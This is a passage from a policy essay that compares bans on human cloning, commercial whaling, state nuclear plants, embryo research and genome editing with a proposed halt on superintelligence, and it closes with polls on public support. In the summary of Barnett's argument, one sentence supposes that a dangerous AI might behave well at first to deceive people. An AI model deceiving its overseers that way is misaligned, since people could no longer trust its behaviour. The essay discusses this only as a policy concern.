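| Rhesus macaque, 2024 | 11 | 1 |

Six of the surrogate mothers who received embryos made from fetal cells became pregnant, and four of them lost the pregnancy. Embryos made from adult cells, which are a better guide to cloning a grown person, produced two live babies, but both soon died. In the 2024 experiment, the Chinese researchers gave the cloned embryo placenta-forming cells from an ordinary embryo, and the resulting monkey lived for more than two years. One survivor from 11 embryos looks much better than two from 80, but a single birth is not enough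 to calculate a success rate, and the team had made 113 embryos to get those 11.

The danger to mother and child is a good explanation for why mainstream medicine stayed away, since no reputable doctor would offer a woman these odds. It explains less about people on the fringe, such as Antinori and Zavos, who pressed on when the odds were far worse. Greely expected the results of 2013 and 2018 to bring out a new generation of would-be cloners and was puzzled that they didn't. By 2020, none had even announced an intention to try.

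Weak demand helps explain why the ban has lasted. Nearly everyone who wants a child has an easier way to have one, and donated eggs and sperm serve most people who can't use their own. The remaining demand would come from a few grieving parents, who would get a different child with the same genes, and perhaps from some billionaires motivated by vanity. The Scientist's *The Reproductive Technology Advances No One Asked For*, by a physician and a bioethicist, questions whether cloning meets any medical need.

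Scientists also lost much of their reason to improve the technique in human cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, and he and another scientist did the same with human cells a year later. This was simpler than cloning and needed neither eggs nor embryos. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, then drew the attention of people who hoped to make a better child rather than copy an existing person. By 2013 most people had lost interest in cloning. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), a report by a council that wants all human cloning banned, complains that Mitalipov's 2013 breakthrough caused almost no public debate.

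Human cloning has never promised much profit either. Several companies clone dogs and livestock, and a champion polo team has played on cloned ponies, but Greely describes these markets as small. A human clone would cost far more and would expose the clinic to lawsuits if anything went wrong. No investor has built a business that depends on lifting the ban, so no industry lobbies against it.

Cloning also has no military use. A clone starts as a baby, so the battalions of cloned soldiers imagined in early newspaper stories would take about eighteen years to raise, and the recruits might not want to fight. An army can get good soldiers much sooner by selecting and training adults. A government that renounced cloning gave its rivals no advantage to use against it, so in the terms used earlier, the defection payoff was close to zero.

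### Disgust and punishment

Advocates of an AI halt usually explain the ban by moral disgust, and that disgust has lasted. Gallup has asked Americans about cloning humans nearly every year since 2001, when 7% called it morally acceptable and 88% morally wrong. Acceptance rose slowly to a peak of 16% in May 2018, a few months after news of the cloned monkeys, and had fallen to 9% by May 2026, when 86% called it wrong. Very few moral opinions are this lopsided or this stable over 25 years.

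Kerry Macintosh of Santa Clara University School of Law, who thinks the bans are a mistake, suggests three reasons why cloning was banned when some other new reproductive technologies were not. Cloning is asexual, which strikes people as unnatural. People also mistakenly believe that a clone would be a copy of a person rather than a separate person with the same genes. Finally, the debate over cloning babies became mixed up with the one over destroying embryos for stem cells. Macintosh thinks heritable genome editing largely escaped these associations. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan puts more weight on the embryos. According to BioEdge's *Cloning ban unconstitutional, says California academic*, he thinks abortion politics explains how cloning became one of the most widely outlawed activities in the world.

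If Macintosh and Caplan are right, the taboo owes a good deal to luck, because cloning happened to offend people's ideas about families when a well-organised movement was already fighting over embryos. Supporters of a halt on AI have no equivalent belief or movement to draw on.

Disgust alone also isn't enough to stop a practice. In 2026 Gallup found that 64% of Americans considered cloning animals morally wrong and 27% found it acceptable, yet American pet owners can legally buy a cloned dog. The comparison isn't exact, because opposition to cloning people is stronger and cloning a pet is different from cloning a child. But it suggests that a business can survive widespread disapproval if it has customers and the law allows it.

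The last explanation is fear of punishment. Cloning a child carries up to ten years in prison in Singapore and up to eight in Slovakia. A scientist who did it could also expect to lose a job, grants and the respect of colleagues. These threats don't deter everyone. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui created babies with edited genes and was sentenced to three years in prison, though Greely suggests that the sentence may have frightened off some imitators.

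The scientists best able to clone a baby had more to lose than almost anyone else if it happened, so they had a selfish reason to help enforce the ban. Steinbock notes that many supporters of research cloning condemned reproductive cloning partly to protect their own work politically. Two well-known cloning scientists, including Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that made Dolly, argued publicly that association with people trying to clone babies could damage stem cell research.

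Something similar could happen in AI if companies with profitable ordinary models saw a reckless rival as a threat to their business. It would be harder to arrange, because several of the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence.

These explanations overlap, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Danger and weak demand probably matter most, because they apply even in countries with no law against cloning. Laws and disgust only had to deter the few people who still wanted to try. Without the bans, somebody might have made a serious attempt by now, but it seems unlikely that there would be thousands of clones.

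### Could the ban end?

Cloning also tests the opposite fear, that a ban will outlive its reasons. In an article discussed by the Center for Genetics and Society, Bernard Lo and colleagues propose keeping the ban on reproductive cloning indefinitely, until there is persuasive evidence of safety and society agrees that cloning is acceptable. They take no position on whether cloning should be legal if it becomes safe, but they insist that any change should follow wide public and legislative debate and not happen merely because nobody renewed a ban. In 1997 the American commission had wanted the opposite, a ban that would expire unless it was renewed.

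Lo's two conditions closely resemble those in the Statement on Superintelligence, which are a scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. For cloning, the public condition is no closer to being met than it was in 2001. Judging by Gallup's figures, about six in seven Americans would still call the procedure wrong if scientists made it perfectly safe tomorrow.

The scientific condition is more awkward because testing it fully would break the ban. Researchers can learn a lot from monkeys, but eventually they can only find out whether cloning is safe for people by cloning a person. A cautious regulator could in principle allow a small human trial after enough good results in animals, as happens with new drugs, but no country with a ban has set out how good those results would have to be. An AI halt would raise the same difficulty, because nobody could fully test whether superintelligence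 was safe without building it.

Many people were indignant in 1978, when the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation was born, but most of the indignation faded as millions of healthy children followed. Advocates of cloning also expected opposition to weaken once a clone existed, so they wanted to produce one before a global ban was in place, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. A ban that works keeps the public from ever meeting the ordinary, healthy child who might change people's minds, so disgust could last as long as the ban does.

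It is too early to call the cloning ban an example of hardening, because with results like those in monkeys, the original safety objection still stands. If cloning became as safe as other fertility treatment and the bans stayed, that would be an example, though few people would lose out. Hardening in AI could do far more harm, because so many people might benefit from a safe superintelligence.

### The argument over a taboo on AI

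Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that keeping AI banned for more than a few decades would probably take something like a global police state. One commenter replied that if the world accepted that advanced AI would by default cause human extinction, a taboo strong enough to sustain the ban would form without a police state. As evidence, the commenter asked how many human clones had ever been born in our world, which is not a police state.

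Barnett conceded that a taboo might stop AI for many decades without a world government, but thought it improbable. Several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build advanced AI, which as far as he knew had never been true of cloning. The commenter answered that eugenics had been popular in polite society until the Nazis. Eugenics is a fair example of a respectable idea becoming shameful, but it took a catastrophe to discredit it, and a halt on superintelligence is supposed to come before the catastrophe. Even after the Nazis, several democracies, including Sweden and some American states, went on sterilising people without proper consent for decades.

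Barnett also compared the costs and rewards. He had read that a single human clone might cost tens of millions of dollars, while he expected that training a dangerous AI would eventually cost about one million dollars. The benefits of an AI that did what its owner wanted would also be much larger than those of a clone and come much sooner. The commenter had no direct answer. One possible answer is that the benefits depend on the AI being safe, so people who believed in the danger would not expect to enjoy them. But this would deter only people who share that belief, and those who break a halt often won't share it.

 

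Barnett's best point is that a dangerous AI model, once trained, can be copied onto other computers at little cost, while each person who wants to clone a child has to start again with new eggs and new surrogate mothers. A cloning ban could therefore fail a dozen times and still prevent nearly all the cloning that would otherwise happen, but a single failure might be enough to end a ban on superintelligence.

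Barnett also pointed out that AI uses the same kind of chips as video games, so a taboo would have to extend to many things people consider harmless. The commenter replied that governments need only ban huge concentrations of chips at first. By the time better training methods made small clusters dangerous, the commenter argued, governments would probably have stopped hardware from improving, and people would have had plenty of time to get used to owning less computing power. This overestimates the time available. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years. A halt might slow that trend a great deal, but then it would rely on limits on research as well as on the taboo.

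Barnett doubted that AI could arouse the disgust that cloning does, because it is only software and few people recoil from GPT-4. The commenter thought people might recoil from it within a year or two, once robots run by AI could do their jobs. But fear of losing a job is different from disgust. A government can reduce that fear with money or new work, while a payment probably wouldn't make most people comfortable with cloning. Many people who dislike AI also use it, and it is hard to maintain a taboo against something people do every day.

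Finally, Barnett doubted that the whole world would ever agree that AI was so dangerous, because the arguments are speculative and a dangerous AI might behave well at first to deceive people. The commenter largely agreed, and compared the task to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before Covid had killed many people, but hoped that governments could be persuaded without a disaster. This was a large concession, because the original claim about a taboo depended on the world already accepting the danger.

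Barnett's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but it also weakens his earlier argument that the long life of cloning bans is evidence that restrictions on AI might last too long. If cloning bans offer little evidence that an AI ban could survive strong demand, they also offer little evidence that one would become entrenched, since strong demand is what would be most likely to end it.

### How much one untested ban can show

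The absence of proven human clones is weak evidence that bans work, because cloning is dangerous and few people want it, so there would probably be no clones even without an effective ban. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking that bans of this kind are equally likely to be effective or useless. The chance of seeing no proven clone by now might be 95% if the bans are effective and 80% if they are useless. Seeing none should then raise this person's confidence in bans only from 50% to 54%. If demand had been so strong that a useless ban had only a 10% chance of producing the same record, confidence should rise to 90%.

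The case is better evidence for two narrower claims: countries can restrict a technology for decades without a treaty, at least when none of them gains by defecting, and a ban can survive elections if no important party wants to repeal it. The cloning bans have lasted through many changes of government, and in most countries the new leaders had no reason to think about them.

The cloning ban faced little commercial pressure, lobbying or growth in the rewards for defection, which are three of the five pressures an AI halt would face. It also faced little public impatience, because few people were waiting for what it prohibited. Bans on things that many people badly wanted would be much better evidence of whether an AI halt could last.

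## Case studies: bans that faced stronger demand

Several bans have faced stronger demand than the ban on human reproductive cloning. Some countries wanted to keep hunting whales, some American states came to want new nuclear plants, and embryologists wanted to study embryos for longer than the rules allowed. Two of these bans had written terms for reviewing or ending them.

The written terms of these bans had less influence than one might expect on whether they lasted. Commercial whaling stayed banned after scientists had worked out how to set safe catches. Illinois and New Jersey cleared the way for new reactors even though the United States still had no permanent place to put the nuclear waste.

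### The whaling moratorium

The countries that have joined a 1946 whaling treaty set limits on their catch through the International Whaling Commission (IWC). For decades they set the limits too high, and one species after another collapsed. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero. Changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so the moratorium would have failed if two of the 25 had voted no.

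The zero limits began with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season along the coasts. They had no end date, but the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* commit the IWC to making "a comprehensive assessment of the effects of this decision on whale stocks" by 1990 at the latest and considering other limits. The members had not decided how many whales would be enough to allow whaling again, and they had promised only to consider a change. Any new limit would again need three-quarters of the votes, and the limit would stay at zero until then. If the zero limits had instead lapsed in 1990 unless the members renewed them, the same voting rule would have favoured the whalers, because slightly more than a quarter of the votes could have blocked renewal.

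The IWC's scientists did much of what the members had asked for. They developed the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a catch limit from estimates of a whale population and records of past catches, and sets it lower when the estimates are less certain. They tested it on simulated populations, including some for which the data were badly wrong. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the members accepted the specification for these calculations at their 1992 meeting. But they did not put it into force, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest the next year. The members endorsed the procedure in 1994 but, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, would not use it until they had also negotiated a framework for inspection and observation.

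They never finished that framework. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) lists three missing pieces, the same three as in 1996: an inspection scheme, a way to keep total catches within the limits, and an amendment writing the system into the IWC's binding rules. By 2007 the talks had reached what the Commission's *Chronological Overview* calls an impasse. In 2010 negotiators tried a compromise that would have allowed some whaling under agreed limits, but the members never adopted it. The hardest points were the size of the catches and international trade, according to the International Whaling Commission (2010).

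Some of the delay had a good reason. In the early 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet whalers had falsified their records for decades, and later research put the unreported catch at about 180,000 whales. A careful formula is of little use if the data are false. But better inspection would not have satisfied every member. *The International Whaling Commission*, a UK Government policy paper on the body's future, states that Britain opposes all whaling apart from limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples. No population estimate could change that position, because it doesn't depend on how many whales there are.

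The 1982 whaling ban could attract votes both from people who wanted hunting to resume once whales had recovered and from people who wanted it to stop for good. A decade later, the two groups disagreed about the ban's purpose, and the opponents of all hunting had enough votes to block any change. A coalition for an AI halt would contain the same disagreement if it included both people who want superintelligence built safely and people who never want it built.

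Whether this is hardening depends partly on the species. Antarctic blue whales are still rare, so the original reason for protecting them stands. Minke whales in the northeast Atlantic are numerous, and the original worry that nobody knew how many whales a country could safely catch has mostly lapsed for them. Opponents of whaling could reply that the cruelty of killing whales now gives them a better reason for the ban. That may be true, but a government that accepted the ban in 1982 because of the promised review could fairly feel that the others had changed the terms.

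### How Norway, Japan and Iceland kept whaling

The members could keep the ban in force, but they couldn't make the countries keenest on whaling obey it. Under the IWC's rules, a country that objects in time to a new limit doesn't have to follow it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, according to the notes to the IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, but Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the ban doesn't apply to them. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In 1995, 1996 and 1997 the IWC called on Norway to stop, and then recorded that it had raised its quota again.

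Japan withdrew its objections in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. American boats were taking over that fishing anyway, and once Japan lost its access, the United States could no longer use the threat. Japan meanwhile began hunting whales in the Antarctic for research, which the treaty permits, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research, and Japan replaced it with a new one. In 2018 Japan asked the other members to allow commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so its departure was only a partial defeat for opponents of whaling.

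Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in time. Instead, it left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium, according to Whale and Dolphin Conservation's *International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013). Several governments protested, and the Dutch Treaty Database records that Mexico refused to regard Iceland as a member at all. Iceland still resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

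The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by these three countries between 1986 and August 2024 (*End Commercial Whaling*, 2024). That is about 1,200 a year, compared with more than 60,000 a year worldwide in the early 1960s. The ban has therefore worked for whales, since a large population can survive a small catch. Weak demand helped, as few people in any of the three countries eat much whale meat. The company that hunts Iceland's fin whales did not hunt in the summer of 2025 because of poor prices in Japan.

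The whaling moratorium remains in force after forty years, although NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, still describes it as "a temporary ban" on its *International Whaling Commission* page. The countries most eager to hunt found legal ways around it, while it stayed just as strict for everyone else. That is tolerable for whales, but if an AI halt went the same way, cautious countries might keep to it long after it was useful, while the few least willing to wait built superintelligence.

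### Nuclear plants and the problem of waste

By contrast, several state restrictions on nuclear power in the United States ended before the condition for ending them was met. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes nuclear power, Rhode Island and California were among the first to adopt restrictions, in 1974 and 1976, and twelve more states followed. Some required a public vote or the legislature's approval for any new plant. Others banned construction until the federal government had a permanent place for spent fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years.

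California's condition is more carefully drafted than any in the main proposals for an AI halt. Under California Public Resources Code § 25524.2, the state's energy commission must first find that a demonstrated method of permanent disposal exists and that the federal government has approved it. The commission doesn't have to wait for a working repository. It reports its finding to the legislature, and either house then has 100 legislative days to reject it by majority vote. If one does, the commission must reconsider. If it reaches the same conclusion again, only a law passed by both houses can overrule it.

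Such a procedure would help a government trying to end an AI halt, because it specifies who decides whether the condition for ending the ban has been met and limits how long one house can obstruct. But California has no power to meet that condition itself. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national nuclear waste repository in 1987, Nevada fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration dropped it. California's ban has lasted fifty years partly because the federal government and Nevada could not settle their dispute over the site. An AI halt that depended on another body finishing its work could also last a long time for reasons unrelated to danger.

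Many supporters of California's ban thought reactors were dangerous, so the waste condition was not quite the real reason for it either. A waste repository in Nevada would not have changed their minds. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the state's law in 1983 because it accepted that the law's purpose was economic: a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early at great expense.

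For a long time states gave up little by keeping these bans, because utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, even where they were legal. The economics are still poor. The two newest American reactors, in Georgia, opened seven years late and $17 billion over budget, according to WTTW's *Amid Push for Nuclear Reactor Construction, Illinois Is One Step Closer* (2026).

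The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts Wisconsin, in 2016, as the first state to repeal its moratorium. The Department of Energy lists Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022 as the next full repeals, and Illinois and New Jersey followed in 2026. On this count, no state repealed its moratorium in the first four decades, but almost half of the states with one did so in the decade that followed. Someone predicting those ten years from the record up to 2015 would have concluded that the bans were permanent. Assuming a constant yearly chance of repeal would not have predicted this pattern either.

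### Had anyone solved the waste problem?

Before its repeal, an Illinois law barred reactors larger than 300 megawatts until a state agency found that the federal government had "identified and approved a demonstrable technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste. The legislature could also approve a plant by statute. The wording appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3604* (2025), a separate bill to delete the condition.

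Legislators lifted the ban on 30 October 2025 without waiting for the agency's finding. The repeal was part of a larger energy package that passed by 37 votes to 22 in the Senate and 70 to 37 in the House, according to Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the package in January 2026. He had vetoed an earlier repeal in 2023 because large reactors were too expensive, and had then signed a law allowing small ones. His stated reasons for both the veto and the later change of mind concerned the cost and supply of electricity rather than waste.

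New Jersey kept a condition on new nuclear plants but made it easier to meet. Its old law required a waste disposal method approved by the federal nuclear regulator, a standard that state officials called outdated and impossible to satisfy. The new law lets the state's environment commissioner approve plants based on safe storage instead, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. Utilities already store spent fuel in pools and casks beside their reactors.

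This looks like erosion, since two states wanted more electricity and dropped or softened a safeguard that stood in the way. But utilities have stored spent fuel at their plants for decades without a serious release of radiation, so legislators may have been right to decide that permanent disposal could wait. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government has learned that its test was too strict or has just lost patience with it. People would have the same argument over an AI halt if a government replaced "proven safe" with "closely monitored", but with much less experience to help settle it.

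### The part played by AI data centres

Growing demand for electricity mattered in Illinois. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs major energy reform bill amid projected shortages*, quotes the bill's sponsor promising that more supply, including nuclear power, would help hold down electricity bills. A few weeks before the signing, state agencies had published the Illinois Power Agency's *2025 Resource Adequacy Study* (2025). It names data centres as the main cause of rising demand on the region's grids and projects a shortfall from 2029 on the grid that serves northern Illinois. The generating capacity required there would rise by 24% between 2025 and 2030.

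The study came out six weeks after the legislature voted, so it can't have caused the vote. Legislators may still have expected the trends it described. The Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition (2025), which supported the package, said it had foreseen them. But nuclear power was only one part of a package that also dealt with batteries, solar power and electricity prices, and nobody can say how the vote would have gone without data centres.

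AI can't explain the earlier repeals, although data centres probably hastened the latest ones. Wisconsin and Kentucky acted years before the current AI boom, and Montana and West Virginia acted before ChatGPT appeared. In California, too, clean-energy policy seems more important than AI. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, attributes much of the change of opinion to the state's goal of getting all its electricity from clean sources by 2045, and reports that lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel.

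Rising demand makes the repeal of a nuclear ban more likely but doesn't guarantee it. California still bans new nuclear plants, though a new law orders an assessment of them (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026). That assessment may lead to repeal, but a similar study in Hawaii ended with advice to keep the ban (Kaufman, *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*, 2026). In New York, where the governor wants more nuclear power, a senior state senator plans to propose a new two-year moratorium (Bloomberg Government, *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*).

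A state with a ban can also buy nuclear power from a neighbour. Californian utilities own part of a plant near Phoenix, Arizona, and Rhode Island lets its utilities buy from plants in nearby states. This probably helped the bans last, since residents could use nuclear power without having a reactor in their state. Under MIRI's draft, members of an AI halt could likewise keep using existing models, which would relieve some of the pressure to end the halt, but not the pressure from people who want something those models can't do.

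Lifting a nuclear ban also takes a long time to have any effect. By August 2026, nine Illinois communities and a university had expressed interest in hosting reactors. New Jersey has gone further, with a law under which the state will seek at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026). A large reactor takes many years to plan and build, so a state that repeals its ban too early has time to reconsider. But if an AI halt left working chips in place, a government that lifted it could start a large training run within weeks.

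### The 14-day rule

The 14-day rule bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. When the rule was first proposed, nobody could grow one for that long, whereas whalers and utilities already knew how to do what governments stopped them from doing. An American advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. Many other countries adopted it, some as law and some only as guidance.

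At around 14 days, an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. An embryo rarely splits into twins after that, so some people regard this as the point at which it becomes a definite individual. Warnock's committee knew that people could argue for other limits, but wanted a precise one that nobody could reinterpret. A limit set in days is about as easy to check as a rule can be, provided inspectors have access to the laboratory.

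For over thirty years the 14-day limit made almost no practical difference, because embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much longer than a week. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept some alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. Other scientists soon called for a longer limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its prohibition on growing embryos beyond 14 days and left the decision to national law and expert review of each project. The Dutch health council recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same a year later.

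These scientists wanted to study embryos past the limit partly because some birth defects and miscarriages begin in the third and fourth weeks of development, which are very hard to study in any other way. Their opponents replied that a limit means little if it moves as soon as anyone reaches it. Both points are fair. The people who set the limit in 1984 could not weigh the benefits of going past it, because nobody then knew how to obtain them.

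No laboratory has published an experiment that deliberately broke the rule, and the change in professional guidelines did not alter the law in Britain or anywhere else. But the guidelines changed within five years of the first serious test, so the quiet decades before that test were poor evidence of how firmly scientists supported the limit. An AI halt that banned only systems far beyond anyone's reach could also seem secure because it had not yet been tested. MIRI's draft avoids this problem because its training cap would restrict developers from the first day.

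Scientists have also found a partial way around the 14-day rule. They can grow stem cells into structures that resemble embryos without using an egg or sperm, and in 2023 several teams made models resembling human embryos at roughly the second week. In many countries the law doesn't count these as embryos, so the limit doesn't apply. This may have helped to preserve the rule, because some researchers can now do some of the research they wanted to do without changing it. A similar workaround would be much less welcome under an AI halt. If developers found a way to build superintelligence that the treaty didn't cover, the danger could return while the treaty remained in force.

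### Heritable genome editing

Bans on heritable genome editing have already had a confirmed violation. Such editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a future child, and that child's descendants, inherit the change. Many countries forbid it, but there is no global treaty. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical trial. The clause expires with each spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Even so, Congress has not debated every year whether the restriction is still needed, because renewing it is much less trouble.

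In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Greely (2019) called the affair a fiasco, citing highly questionable consent, apparent fraud and the violation of a strong global consensus. That consensus did not stop one scientist with access to a fertility clinic and CRISPR, a cheap technique that thousands of laboratories know how to use.

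But nobody else rushed to follow. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced plans in 2019 to edit embryos for a pregnancy but did not carry them out. As with cloning, countries lost nothing by keeping to the norm, because a few edited children in China did not threaten anyone else. That made restraint much easier than in the stag hunt described earlier.

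The episode did change what scientists were arguing about. Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky (2020), in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*, complained that the old consensus against heritable editing had collapsed and that experts were drawing up a roadmap for it. Croydon (2022), in *In It Together*, still described a de facto global moratorium. Both descriptions were accurate, since most scientists agreed that nobody should try heritable editing yet but disagreed about whether anybody ever should.

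In 2019 a group of prominent scientists proposed in *Nature* to make the moratorium formal. According to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*, they wanted an international agreement not to permit pregnancies from edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met". They suggested a five-year moratorium rather than a permanent ban. After that, according to a later BioEdge article, a country could allow editing on its own once it had met conditions that included public notice and international discussion. The Statement on Superintelligence has no provision for one country to go ahead alone, and adding one would be dangerous because a mistake with superintelligence would not stay inside the country that made it.

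Kerry Macintosh, the law professor who also opposes cloning bans, predicted in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium* that a temporary moratorium would not stay temporary. Participating countries might ban editing or postpone it indefinitely, she argues. The moratorium might also discourage the basic research that could make editing safe, in which case the danger would persist partly because of the moratorium. Carlsmith has a similar worry about strict limits on AI research.

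Governments never adopted the five-year moratorium, which would have expired in 2024. In 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for ten years instead. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated that call in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They asked for a moratorium that would last at least ten years and continue until there are robust ethical and legal frameworks, a condition that would be very hard to check.

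This partly supports Macintosh, but Smith and Hunt's safety objection still applies. They mention mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the intended change, so a test on a few cells can miss errors in the others. They also argue that there is little medical need, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Hunt has led a trade association for companies that develop gene therapies for existing patients, and those companies could suffer if another scandal turned the public against all gene editing. Cloning scientists had the same selfish reason to oppose cloned babies.

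Other companies would gain from ending the restraint. In 2025 two American startups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said publicly that they were working towards editing embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million and promised not to attempt a pregnancy until research showed that it would be safe. That is very little money compared with the investment in AI, but it means some people now have a financial interest in changing the law. If editing becomes safer and people start asking clinics for it, the norm will be much harder to maintain over the next ten years than it was over the last ten.

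### The cases compared

The table adds cloning for comparison. The entries for demand are rough judgements, because nobody has measured it on a common scale.

| Ban | Demand | Able actors | Exit criteria | Defections | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Moderate in a few countries, now weak | A handful of whaling countries | A review by 1990, but no threshold for resuming | Norway, Japan and Iceland, openly and mostly by legal routes | In force, with limited whaling outside it |
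| New nuclear plants in US states | Low for decades, then rising | Large utilities with federal approval | Approved waste disposal, in many states | No illegal plants, but some states import nuclear power | Six repeals, none because of a solution to waste |
| 14-day rule | Strong among a small number of scientists | A few laboratories, since 2016 | None | None published | Professional guidelines looser, many laws unchanged |
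| Heritable genome editing | Low but growing | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Several proposals, none agreed worldwide | He Jiankui, 2018 | Mostly holding, with companies preparing |
| Reproductive cloning | Very low | A few specialist teams | None in most countries | None proved | Holding |

Changes in demand seem to explain how long these bans lasted better than their exit criteria do. The nuclear bans were stable while few utilities wanted to build plants, and states began lifting them when they wanted more clean electricity. The 14-day rule was secure until scientists could make use of more than 14 days. Weak demand is a large part of why the whaling ban held elsewhere even though three countries were determined to keep whaling. Demand for superintelligence would probably be far stronger than demand for anything in the table, and it would come from the same governments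 that had to enforce the halt.

These cases can't provide a survival rate, though, because the table includes only bans that lasted long enough to attract attention. Suppose governments adopt 100 bans and each has a 10% chance of collapsing every year. After 30 years, about four are left, and someone who studied only those four would greatly overestimate how durable bans are. Comparisons within one case, such as nuclear policy before and after demand rose, are less biased, but they still include only bans that were strong enough to survive until the change.

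The same selection of cases overstates how often temporary bans become permanent, because it leaves out those that ended on time. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year, and the work resumed. The United States stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted that pause in 2017, after officials wrote a procedure for reviewing such projects. Critics still dispute whether that procedure was strict enough.

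## Surveys: public support for a halt and how long it might last

Demand affected how long those bans lasted more than exit criteria did, and some of the demand for AI comes from voters. American voters seem to want superintelligence much less than the companies building it do, and in most polls on the question, a majority supports pausing or banning it. But support for a ban falls to about a fifth of respondents when they can choose safety rules instead, and nobody has measured how long the public would tolerate a halt.

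### How many people want a halt

One of the highest recent figures comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. In September 2026 it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with 63% support among Republicans. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Voters could only accept or reject both parts together, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either part alone.

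The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, sponsored an earlier poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Just under two-thirds of the 2,000 American adults polled supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have supported both, although a government could not do both at once. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another 2026 survey by the same firm, in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

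*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) has the most informative questions, because they made voters choose between policies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, probably has the best sample. NORC recruits its panel at random, while the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up to take online surveys. But the AP-NORC questions were about the pace of AI, not a halt.

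| Poll | Americans asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Pause immediately until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same | The same | Temporary ban or mandatory safety rules? | 21% ban, 66% rules |
| The same | The same | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
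| Data for Progress, September 2026 | 1,300+ likely voters | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

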